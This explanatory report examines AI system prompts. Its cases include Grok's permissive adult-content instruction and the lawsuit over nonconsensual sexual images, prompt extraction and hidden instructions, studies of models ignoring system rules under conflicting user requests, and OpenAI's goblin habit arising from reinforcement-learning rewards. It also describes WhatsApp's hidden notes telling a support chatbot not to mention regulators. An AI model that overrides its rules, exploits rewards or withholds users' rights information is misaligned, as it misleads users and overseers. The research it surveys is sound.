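### Grok's prompt in 2026

In 2026, Grok's system prompt became evidence in a lawsuit. In late December 2025, Grok had begun producing large numbers of sexualized images of real people without their consent. Jess Asato, a member of the British Parliament, said users made such images of her after she criticized Musk and Grok. She sued xAI at the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law.

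Her lawyers cite an instruction that Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that the prompt also instructed the model to "assume good intent". But the prompt instructed Grok not to help users who were "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity", according to NDTV's *UK Lawmaker Seeks Order To Stop Grok From Generating Sexualised Images*. xAI had not filed a response when NDTV published its report.

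The prompt is good evidence of what xAI told Grok to permit, but weaker evidence of what caused any particular image, because Grok's training and safety filters also affected the result. Asato's claim covers the training and filters too. Her lawyers said no earlier case had applied data protection and privacy law to an AI developer in this way. If she succeeds, a permissive instruction could become a legal liability, and other companies would have a new reason to write their prompts carefully and to keep them private.

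In March 2026, xAI, by then part of SpaceX, limited Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*. The limit may reduce the number of bad replies, but it also means fewer people are testing the bot where others can see the results.

xAI has also let its published prompts go out of date. On xAI's GitHub page in September 2026, the prompt collection showed its last update as November 18, 2025, although the company had updated several other projects that month or the month before. By April 2026, other people had already extracted a prompt for a newer version, Grok 4.2. Unless xAI left Grok's instructions alone for ten months, it was no longer publishing every change as it had promised.

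### Which companies publish their prompts

Anthropic has published the system prompts of Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and keeps a record of changes. In its November 2025 review of eight companies, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main chatbots. OpenAI publishes the code of its coding agent Codex, including a system prompt that bans needless talk of goblins, but the review found that it did not publish ChatGPT's prompt.

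| Company | Published prompts | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's website and mobile apps | Descriptions of tools, and the API |
| xAI | Grok's website, its features on X and text added for API customers | No updates between November 2025 and September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Codex, as part of its code | ChatGPT |
| Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | None for their main systems | Everything |

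The gap in the API matters less than it may seem, because companies that build on Claude through the API write their own system prompts. Their customers would have to get those prompts from the companies, not from Anthropic. Likewise, whoever runs a copy of an open model, such as Z.ai's, chooses its system prompt.

Publishing system prompts lets outsiders follow changes in policy. Neumann and colleagues describe how Anthropic's prompt at first allowed creative writing with sexual or violent themes within bounds, then some months later prohibited graphic content of this kind. Without the published prompts, a novelist whose requests Claude had started refusing couldn't have known whether Anthropic had changed the model, the prompt or neither.

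### The collection of extracted prompts

For most chatbots, the public depends on prompts that users have extracted. The best-known collection belongs to Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who describes himself as an AI hobbyist from Iceland. Kevin Schaul wrote about it in The Washington Post in May 2026. RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) gives the article's title as *See the hidden rules behind AI. Then use them to rewrite this article*. According to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek account of the article, the prompts range from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot.

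The longest would take up about 46,000 tokens, assuming six characters a word including the space. That is less than 5% of the largest Claude context window, but a person would need almost two hours to read it.

Most of the instructions concern the chatbot's personality or the company's policies. For example, Claude must never reproduce song lyrics, and ChatGPT must avoid certain stock phrases. Grok's prompt contains the line about adult content that Asato's lawyers cite. It also includes an instruction not to rely on the views of Musk or xAI when a user asks for Grok's personal opinion on a controversial political subject. This instruction is similar to the line xAI added in July 2025.

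Some of the text supplies news. Willison quotes a passage from Claude's prompt about the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 and their return on July 1, both after Claude's training data ended. Without this passage, Claude might have denied that the suspension took place.

About 7,500 GitHub users had marked the collection with a star as of July 2025. Trendshift, a site that tracks GitHub projects, counted 37,700 stars and 17 contributors in April 2026.

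Researchers use extracted prompts too, because companies have published so few official ones. Neumann and colleagues assembled 1,309 system prompts, but companies had published only 13 of them for their own chatbots (nine from Anthropic and four from xAI). Most of the others came from the customized versions of ChatGPT that users can build.

Extracted prompts are less reliable than published ones because a model can leave out or invent part of the text. Neumann and colleagues checked prompts extracted from open-source systems against the code, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this for ChatGPT. An apparent refusal to reveal a prompt can also mislead. When a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy would not show its instructions, Willison first took this for a deliberate restriction, but later added that it might be a display fault.

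### Why a published prompt may be incomplete

A company can publish a genuine system prompt and still not disclose much of the text its model receives. The published Claude prompts omit the tool descriptions, which list actions the model can take, such as searching the web, and specify when to take them. These descriptions can affect answers as much as the main prompt does. A model instructed to search for recent news, for example, may answer differently from one that relies on its training.

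Some instructions are added later in the conversation, after the system prompt. In April 2026, OpenAI gave Codex a feature that keeps it working until it judges that it has reached a goal or used up its token allowance. Willison found that this works mainly through two prompts that the software inserts at the end of a turn. Programmers can find them in Codex's open code, but someone who read only the opening system prompt would miss them.

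The published text may also be a template, with gaps that software fills in for each conversation with details such as the date or information about the user. GitHub lists Jinja, a language for templates, as the main language of xAI's prompt collection. Publishing Claude Code's template, for example, would not have shown users the commit message that triggered the HERMES.md billing rule.

Companies can also fail to keep the published copy up to date. In July 2025, xAI was updating its GitHub collection by hand. Willison considered this inadequate and suggested that the collection should update automatically whenever xAI put a new prompt into use. Automatic updates would have kept the collection current in 2026, but they would have revealed the July 7 instructions only if they recorded the whole text sent to the model, including anything other software had added.

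Finally, even a complete prompt doesn't show what the company has trained into the model, such as the political censorship in DeepSeek's R1. A company could hide a political preference by removing it from the prompt and training the model on examples that express it.

### What the US government asks of vendors

The 2025 executive order on "woke AI" requires the language models US agencies buy to be truthful and bans undisclosed partisan judgments in them. A developer that published a partisan instruction could argue that the ban didn't apply because users had ready access to the instruction. The model would still have to be truthful, and an instruction to ignore certain sources, like Grok's in February, would probably violate that requirement.

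Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought heads the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. For every purchase of a language model, agencies must request four things from the vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data
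- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

The system prompt is not among them, but an agency may ask for it if it decides that it needs more information, as it might for a chatbot that serves the public. It may also ask what kinds of output the vendor's filters restrict, and whether a reseller has added its own prompts or filters to another company's model. Vought advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's parameters. The vendor gives this information to the agency, so citizens who use a government chatbot may never see it.

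These rules apply to contracts that agencies put out to bid after December 11, 2025. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy's letter *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applied the requirements to that department's contracts in May. Lawfare criticizes Vought's guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts a "free pass". The second criticism is a little too strong, because Vought tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. But "where practicable" gives agencies plenty of room to wait until then.

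The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has since softened its own version. Its March 2026 draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles. The June draft required them to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. The final clause of September 28 dropped most mentions of the principles, after objections from industry. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

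The government may still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Such tests could catch a political instruction without anyone seeing the prompt, but only if they covered the instruction's subject. A test that didn't mention misinformation would have missed Grok's February instruction. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that vendors must also disclose whether they have changed a model to comply with a foreign government's requirements. China's rules for AI services would be one example of such requirements.

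The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and GSA plans a formal rule after another round of public comments. The executive order still applies despite the softer wording (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*), and GSA can still request documents related to its principles. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless his office extends or withdraws it.

### What the EU's code asks of developers

The European Union's duty is more direct but covers fewer companies. The AI Act regulates developers of general-purpose models, which can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and requires companies that sign to write a report on each one. The report must include the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, according to the text quoted by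 the Future of Life Institute.

The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the measure doesn't by itself make a prompt public. It also doesn't settle how to deal with a model that runs under many prompts. xAI alone uses separate prompts for its website, reply bot and other features, and thousands of other companies may write their own for the same model. The Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2026, but a company that hasn't signed the code may choose another way to comply.

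### Secrecy and disclosure

Companies have two main reasons to keep system prompts secret. A good prompt can take a lot of work to write, and competitors could copy it. Seeing the prompt can also help people get around its rules, or write text that tricks the model into disobeying them. Neumann and colleagues accept both as legitimate concerns.

Extraction weakens both arguments. Competitors and people with bad intentions can already read Johnson's collection, so secrecy mostly keeps the prompt from ordinary users, who don't look for it. xAI publishes its prompts under a license that lets others reuse them. A deployer that needs a rule to work even when people know about it should enforce it with an output filter as well as a prompt.

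The argument that publishing a prompt helps people bypass it is stronger for specific details than for general policy. If a shop's prompt lists the signs of a fraudulent refund request, publishing the list would help fraudsters more than honest customers. The shop could publish the rest of the prompt and state that it has withheld its fraud checks. The same argument would not justify withholding an instruction to ignore criticism of the company's owner.

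The main argument for disclosure is that users otherwise can't tell the model's tendencies from the deployer's choices. Someone who saw Grok leave Trump out of an answer in February 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the evidence didn't support naming him. Prompts are also much easier to examine than a model's parameters, since they are written in ordinary language. RC Trust, the German research center where Neumann works, reports that 89% of participants in the *Who Controls the Conversation?* survey wanted more transparency about system prompts, and 79% wanted some control over them. The survey had only 109 participants, and they had just read an explanation of system prompts, so the figures may overstate how much the public cares.

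Disclosure works best against instructions that are objectionable in themselves. Anyone could see what was wrong with the February instruction, and users got it removed within days. The July instructions looked mostly harmless, and even xAI had to run experiments to find out which ones mattered. Few users will read a 27,000-word prompt, either. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) observes that anyone can read prompts but that they are hard to scan, and that Claude's contains many small fixes for particular problems.

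Neumann and colleagues note that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of what their prompts do. Deployers could publish test results along with their system prompts. Before changing a prompt, a deployer could run the old and new versions on the same questions and publish the differences. For a bot that replies on social media, the test should include hostile threads as well as polite questions, because the July instructions caused harm when Grok was answering extremists.

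## Single instructions in the system prompts of Codex and Claude Code

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each explained why it had added a line to its coding agent's system prompt. OpenAI wanted to stop Codex from talking about goblins, which its model had learned to do in training. Anthropic wanted Claude Code to write less, and discovered only after release that the line made the agent slightly worse at programming.

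### Goblins in Codex

OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5, the model in Codex, not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the line twice in the system prompt OpenAI had published with Codex's code, but could only guess why it was there. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) then traced the habit of mentioning such creatures back through several models.

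The first signs came in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as the average response in other settings.

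The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explains some of the mentions of goblins and gremlins. The rest came from reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI had rewarded answers that suited the personality. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to be higher for answers with those words.

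OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks this happened through a feedback loop, in which the model mentioned goblins more often because they earned rewards, and some of its answers then became examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. The explanation is convincing, although a comparison with a model trained without the reward would have been a more direct test.

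In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added the line to Codex's prompt as a stopgap.

An outright ban on the words would have blocked legitimate uses. A programmer building a moderation tool may need to discuss trolls, and "pigeonhole sort" is an algorithm. The exception for relevant creatures leaves such cases to the model's judgment, so the instruction can't guarantee that an answer won't mention goblins. OpenAI gave no figures for how well the instruction worked. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions one user who still saw creatures after the update, but this is only an anecdote.

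OpenAI published a command for users who liked the goblins and wanted them back. It applies a keyword filter to the system prompt by copying Codex's instructions and deleting every line that contains "goblins", then starts Codex with the remaining lines.

### A word limit in Claude Code

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic therefore added two limits to Claude Code's system prompt when it released the model on April 16: at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in the final response "unless the task requires more detail".

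Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks without finding any loss of quality. It then ran broader evaluations while investigating complaints about Claude Code, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20, four days after introducing it.

Anthropic doesn't explain how the limits caused the drop. One possibility is that the text between tool calls helps the model as well as the user, because everything the model writes becomes part of the context for its next step. A note about why a test failed might be useful ten steps later. The exception for tasks that need more detail covered only the final response, so Claude had no explicit permission to write a longer note between tool calls.

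The word limit can't have caused most of the complaints, which had begun in early March. Anthropic traced the others to two earlier changes:

- On March 4, it reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.

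These changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, as Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, so users also had no official copy to check.

A 3% drop is easy to miss. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks without a certain line in its system prompt and 77% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 2,900 separate tasks for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number, but even a large test will miss the drop if it leaves out the kind of task the line affects.

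### Removing one line at a time

Anthropic tested the word limit by ablation, the method of removing one part at a time that xAI had used to find the instructions behind Grok's posts in July 2025. The effect of a line is

score with the full prompt − score without that line

A negative result means that the line does harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the model, tasks, stopping conditions and number of retries must stay the same, or a change in one of them could cause the difference.

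Removing one line at a time measures each line's effect only in the presence of all the others. Suppose a prompt contains both "be brief" and "write at most 100 words", and either one alone lowers the score from 80 to 77. If the two together also give 77, removing one changes nothing, and both look harmless. To find the problem, the tester has to remove them together. A prompt with 20 lines has 20 single removals but 190 pairs, and more than a million combinations in all. Combinations matter for Claude Code's word limit, because Anthropic says the limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

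The same instruction can also affect models very differently, so testing it on one model may not show whether another needs it. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) tests agents that assign standard diagnosis codes to medical notes. One ablation removes only an instruction about the order of codes for external causes, such as a fall. Claude Opus 4.6's scores on F1, a measure of accuracy, changed by at most 0.03. GPT-5.2 was also stable on rarer codes, but its score on common ones fell from 0.322 to 0.091.

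Anthropic took account of this in its new rules for Claude Code. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to continue testing the effect of individual lines. It will restrict instructions written for one model to that model. Changes that might make Claude less capable will also have a longer trial period and reach users gradually. More of Anthropic's staff will use the public version of Claude Code, which might reveal problems that the evaluations don't cover.

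Three months later, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default, because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones. The new prompt tells it to match the surrounding code.

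Anthropic had also found contradictory instructions within single requests, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". They came from the system prompt, the user and other files that Claude Code loads. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it needed more reasoning to do so. Shortening the prompt was probably a good decision, though Anthropic's tests of the word limit had also found no measurable loss before its release.

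### Training models to rank instructions

The word limit did harm because Claude followed it, though deployers more often worry that a model will ignore the system prompt, especially when a user asks for something else.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models of the time often gave a developer's instructions no more weight than text from users or websites. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the system prompt, then the user, then the output of tools, such as search results.

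The model still had to follow users' instructions that were compatible with the system prompt. If a computer shop's chatbot has to stick to computers, it should agree to answer in Spanish but not to explain fluid dynamics. Wallace and colleagues used a different kind of training example for each case:

- **Compatible instructions.** They split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts and distributed these between the system prompt and the user's message. The model learned to give the same answer as if the whole request had been in one place.
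- **Conflicting instructions.** The model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed.

The training improved results on all the main safety tests, by up to 63%. It established the system prompt's authority much better than describing the ranking in the prompt did. The trained model followed harmless instructions nearly as well as before on most tests, but it refused too often on two sets of harmless requests designed to look suspicious.

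OpenAI has since added a rank for developers, between its own system messages and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a rule about sets of answers. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the set of answers that the higher-ranked instructions allow, and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the next instructions in rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

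Suppose the shop limits answers to 100 words. If a customer asks for French, the model should write up to 100 words of French. If the customer asks for at least 300 words, no answer can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the customer's request. The rule treats all of a user's instructions as one set, so if the customer made both requests together, the rule taken literally would also discard the request for French, though a sensible model would still answer in French.

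### How often the system prompt prevails

A year after Wallace and colleagues published their results, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Control Illusion* that models often failed to apply the ranking even to simple formatting rules. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". For each pair, they put one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, for 1,200 tests in all.

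The six models followed a rule between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time when it was the only one given. The table shows how often they followed only the system prompt's rule when it conflicted with another rule, averaged over several prompt wordings.

| Model | System prompt's rule followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% |
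| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% |

Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised GPT-4o's rate from 47.0% to 63.8% on the simpler prompts, but only from 35.8% to 40.7% on longer, more realistic ones. Labeling the two rules and stating in the system prompt which one took priority worked much better, raising Llama 3.1 70B's rate from 14.2% to 75.8%. But this is often impractical, because a deployer doesn't know in advance which rules a user will write. All six models also favored lowercase over capitals and more than ten sentences over fewer than five, regardless of which rule came from the system prompt and which from the user.

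The two OpenAI models did best, which Geng and colleagues attribute to the models' training in ranking instructions, so these results don't show that the earlier training failed. When these models pointed out a conflict, they almost never went on to follow the user's rule. But GPT-4o pointed one out in only 12.0% of its answers and GPT-4o mini in 2.2%, so this helped little overall.

The test may also be stricter than many deployers would want. A shop that asks for detailed answers probably doesn't mind if the model gives a short one when a customer requests it, but Geng and colleagues count that as a failure. The shop would care more if the model ignored a ban on discussing competitors.

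*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) also tested rules of this second kind. Its 499 conflicts between system prompt and user include restrictions on topics, confidential data and tool use. The 32 model configurations, each tested five times, followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases on average. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1% and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. When the user's request was compatible with the system prompt, the average success rate was 96.6%.

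The averages for different kinds of rule varied widely:

| Rule in the system prompt | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Stay within certain topics or opinions | 93.8% |
| Use a tool only with permitted settings or targets | 91.5% |
| Keep to a certain format or wording | 84.5% |
| Report information accurately and completely | 84.5% |
| Keep certain information confidential | 82.0% |
| Don't use certain tools, or any at all | 71.0% |

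Models followed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. A deployer who doesn't want a chatbot to issue refunds should therefore withhold the refund tool instead of relying on an instruction not to use it.

Firmer wording helped here too. McCauley and colleagues repeated 99 conflicts with different wording. Models followed a plain rule 78.3% of the time, and 93.2% when the prompt added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. Qwen 3 improved from 33.1% to 70.6%, and GPT-5.4 from 98.4% to 100%. The average fell to 85.0% when the prompt also prescribed the exact refusal, but to pass, models then had to give that refusal as well as obey the rule.

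An average of 84.6% is still low for a rule that users challenge repeatedly. If conflicts were independent, a model with this score would follow the system prompt through ten in a row 19% of the time, compared with 84% for a model that scored 98.3%. In practice, failures are probably concentrated in certain kinds of request, so some rules would almost always hold while others would soon fail.

### Whether the system prompt carries any authority

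A model may follow the system prompt only because the prompt comes first or because it happens to match what the model already tends to do. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a control that puts both instructions in the user's message. It uses 41 harmless conflicts about things like language, tone and format, and eight models that anyone can download.

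Every model followed a single instruction at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt conflicted with the user's instruction, the models followed the system prompt in anywhere from 10% of answers (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96% (the best model). The next table compares this conflict condition, using plainly worded instructions, with the control. A positive number means a model followed an instruction more often when the instruction was in the system prompt.

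| Model | Effect of using the system prompt (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 |
| Two Llama models | −26 and −29 |

For the last three models, putting an instruction in the system prompt worked less well than putting it in the user's message. Gemma-3-27B's software merges the system prompt with the user's message before the model reads either, which explains its result.

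Llama-3.1-8B's 10% is almost the same as its score in *Control Illusion*, although the two studies used different conflicts. This suggests that the much higher scores of some 2026 models reflect real improvement, not just easier tests. But a deployer can't assume that any given model has improved. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), which tests system prompts in conversations that include images, also finds that good results with text don't guarantee good results with images.

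### Newer training and its side effects

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make GPT-5-Mini follow the ranking more reliably. They chose tasks that were easy apart from the conflict, such as including a particular word, so that a short program could check each answer. Another model wrote the conflicting messages and adapted them as GPT-5-Mini improved. Some tasks contained no real conflict, and the model lost its reward if it refused them.

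In a separate test of conflicts between system and user, the success rate rose from 84% to 95%. It rose from 83% to 95% for conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 86% for those between OpenAI's system messages and the developer. The training made the model slightly worse in ordinary conversation. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well its style suited users fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

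*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) identified a gap in the training data that OpenAI and Nvidia had used. The paper distinguishes a goal, such as summarizing a paper, from a constraint on how to do it, such as using three bullet points. In the existing examples, constraints conflicted with each other or with goals, but goals never conflicted with other goals.

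To fill the gap, Chen and colleagues generated 9,544 examples in which each message is an instruction to process the other. In one, the system prompt is an instruction to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message is an instruction to swap the capital and small letters in the system prompt. The right answer is the user's message, unchanged, between the tags. Nobody would make such a request in practice, but the example teaches the model to treat the lower-ranked message as text to process.

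They measured the results on four existing tests, including the one from *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which covers six languages. They divided each model's performance on tasks with a conflict by its performance on the same tasks without one. Training on the new examples raised this ratio by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. Adding the new examples to some of Nvidia's existing ones raised it by 18.0 and 10.5 points compared with using Nvidia's alone. Average performance on tasks without conflicts rose or fell by less than two points.

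A few ratios exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues regard this as a sign of excessive caution and recommend including examples without conflicts. They didn't test the trained models against people who adapt their requests to get around the training.

A deployer can still lose these gains by using a poor scorer to choose among several answers. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests models that judge how well answers follow instructions. When the system prompt conflicted with the user's instructions, the judges tended to rate answers that obeyed the user higher. Most did significantly worse than random guessing on a set of examples where such conflicts were common. Best-of-n selection with such a judge could show the user an answer that violates the system prompt even when other candidates follow it.

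## Unseen instructions in WhatsApp's support chatbot and in long Claude conversations

Hidden instructions can also reach a model after the system prompt. A deployer can store them with a document that the model looks up, as WhatsApp probably did in its support chatbot, or add them to the end of a user's message, as Anthropic has confirmed it does with Claude.

### Notes in the source code of WhatsApp's help pages

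On October 8, 2026, Redact, a company that sells tools for deleting social media posts, found that the source code of a WhatsApp help page contained text that didn't appear on the screen. It then read all 545 pages that WhatsApp's help center links to. Saltman (2026) reports in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that 80 of them contained hidden text written for an AI, in 102 blocks. Saltman published the findings on October 19, and *Wired* covered them the same day.

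Dan Saltman founded Redact, which benefits from publicity about how hard it is to delete an account. But the findings are easy to check, because the Internet Archive's October 9 copy of one page still contains the hidden text.

That page explains how to delete a WhatsApp account. People can do this only in the app, on their main phone and with a working number, so anyone who has lost the phone or the number has to wait. WhatsApp removes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones generally after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The hidden note repeated these periods and added three instructions for the chatbot:

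- Do not recommend "contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."
- Do not suggest that WhatsApp can delete the account manually.
- Do not recommend using a different phone with an active number.

Saltman complains that the only answer this left a locked-out user was to wait up to a year. That is the American figure, and in Europe, where a data protection authority could take up the complaint, the wait would usually be about four months.

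The second controversial note was on the page about reporting and blocking. If a user mentioned legal action, a lawyer or a court, the chatbot had to avoid quoting WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discussing the company's liability, or citing privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), "including when a user raises them directly". The note did say that users should consult a qualified lawyer about legal matters.

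### How a help article can carry instructions to a model

Many support chatbots look up a company's help articles before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose that a customer who has lost a phone asks how to delete an account:

1. The deployer's software compares the question with the stored articles and picks the most relevant one.
2. It copies that article into the context window, along with any notes for the model that staff have stored with it.
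3. The model reads the article, the notes and the question together and writes an answer.

The website can use the same stored article, but its software has to leave out the notes. Cornelißen (2026), in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, attributes their exposure to a mistake in the web page templates.

WhatsApp confirmed that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot, but the published accounts of its reply don't explain how the notes reached the model, so retrieval is an inference. It fits the evidence well, because the two controversial notes followed visible text on related subjects. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the text was near an element called HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude, in which "LLM" stands for large language model. But WhatsApp could also have gathered all the notes into one long system prompt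 or used them to train the chatbot.

If the notes were retrieved along with the help articles, each one applied only when the software retrieved its article. This saves space in the context window, but a rule can be missing when it is relevant. If a customer asked about deleting an account and mentioned a lawyer, the software might have retrieved only the deletion article. The ban on citing privacy law was stored with a different article, so the chatbot could have explained the GDPR.

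OpenAI trains its models to rank text from tools below the user's requests. A deployer who wanted such a model to obey notes in retrieved help articles would therefore have to authorize those notes somewhere else, such as in the system prompt.

### Whose interests WhatsApp's notes served

Most of the 102 blocks were harmless, and some protected users. The examples below come from Saltman, the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid and the Argentine news site Infobae. The second column is a judgment, and some cases are debatable.

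| Instruction to the chatbot | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|
| Don't suggest that a minor give a false age | User |
| Don't advise a scam victim to delete messages that could serve as evidence | User |
| Avoid risky shortcuts in two-step verification | User |
| Send people with payment problems to the app store that charged them | Both |
| Treat a user's deafness as background information, not as the request itself | Both |
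| Don't mention features that aren't public yet | WhatsApp |
| Don't explain how WhatsApp reviews reports or how long this takes | WhatsApp |
| Present a ban as final if the app offers no review | WhatsApp |
| Don't cite privacy law when a user mentions a lawyer | WhatsApp |
| Don't recommend a regulator to a locked-out user | WhatsApp |

Secrecy about how WhatsApp reviews reports may also protect users by making it harder for abusers to avoid detection. The instruction not to offer manual deletion, which isn't in the table, may protect users too. TecnoAndroid points out that WhatsApp may have security reasons to refuse when it can't verify who is asking. Otherwise, a stranger might get somebody else's account deleted.

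There is also a reasonable case for keeping a support chatbot out of legal disputes, because it could get the law wrong and hurt both the user and the company. Cornelißen cites a German court ruling against Google as evidence that a chatbot's answer legally counts as the company's own statement.

This argument doesn't justify hiding the regulator. Cornelißen points out that telling someone a regulator exists is not legal advice. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe names the Irish Data Protection Commission and mentions the right to complain to any other competent authority. The chatbot could have repeated that passage. Cornelißen recommends fixed answers, checked by lawyers, for any information that users are legally entitled to receive.

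The notes didn't change anyone's rights. Under the GDPR, people can request deletion of their data and complain to a regulator whether or not a chatbot mentions these rights. But people who ask a support chatbot for help are probably less likely than others to have read the privacy policy.

### WhatsApp's reply and the limits of the evidence

Saltman found both controversial notes still in place at 21:40 UTC on October 15. By 02:08 UTC on October 18, all 102 blocks were gone. Infobae reports that WhatsApp removed them after *Wired* contacted Meta, its parent company.

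Joshua Breckman, a WhatsApp spokesperson, told *Wired* that a bug had exposed the text and that the company had fixed it. He said WhatsApp wanted its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". He added that the company gives users clear information about their data rights and how to exercise them.

TecnoAndroid notes that WhatsApp admitted a mistake in exposing the rules, not in having them. None of these accounts mentions a change to the rules, so the chatbot may still be using them.

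The evidence consists of instructions and includes no conversations. Redact didn't test how the chatbot behaved, and nobody has shown that a particular user failed to hear about a regulator because of the note. Models don't always follow their instructions, so the chatbot may have recommended a regulator despite the note. It may also have rarely recommended one without the note. WhatsApp could measure the note's effect by asking the chatbot the same questions many times with and without it, but outsiders can't add or remove the note.

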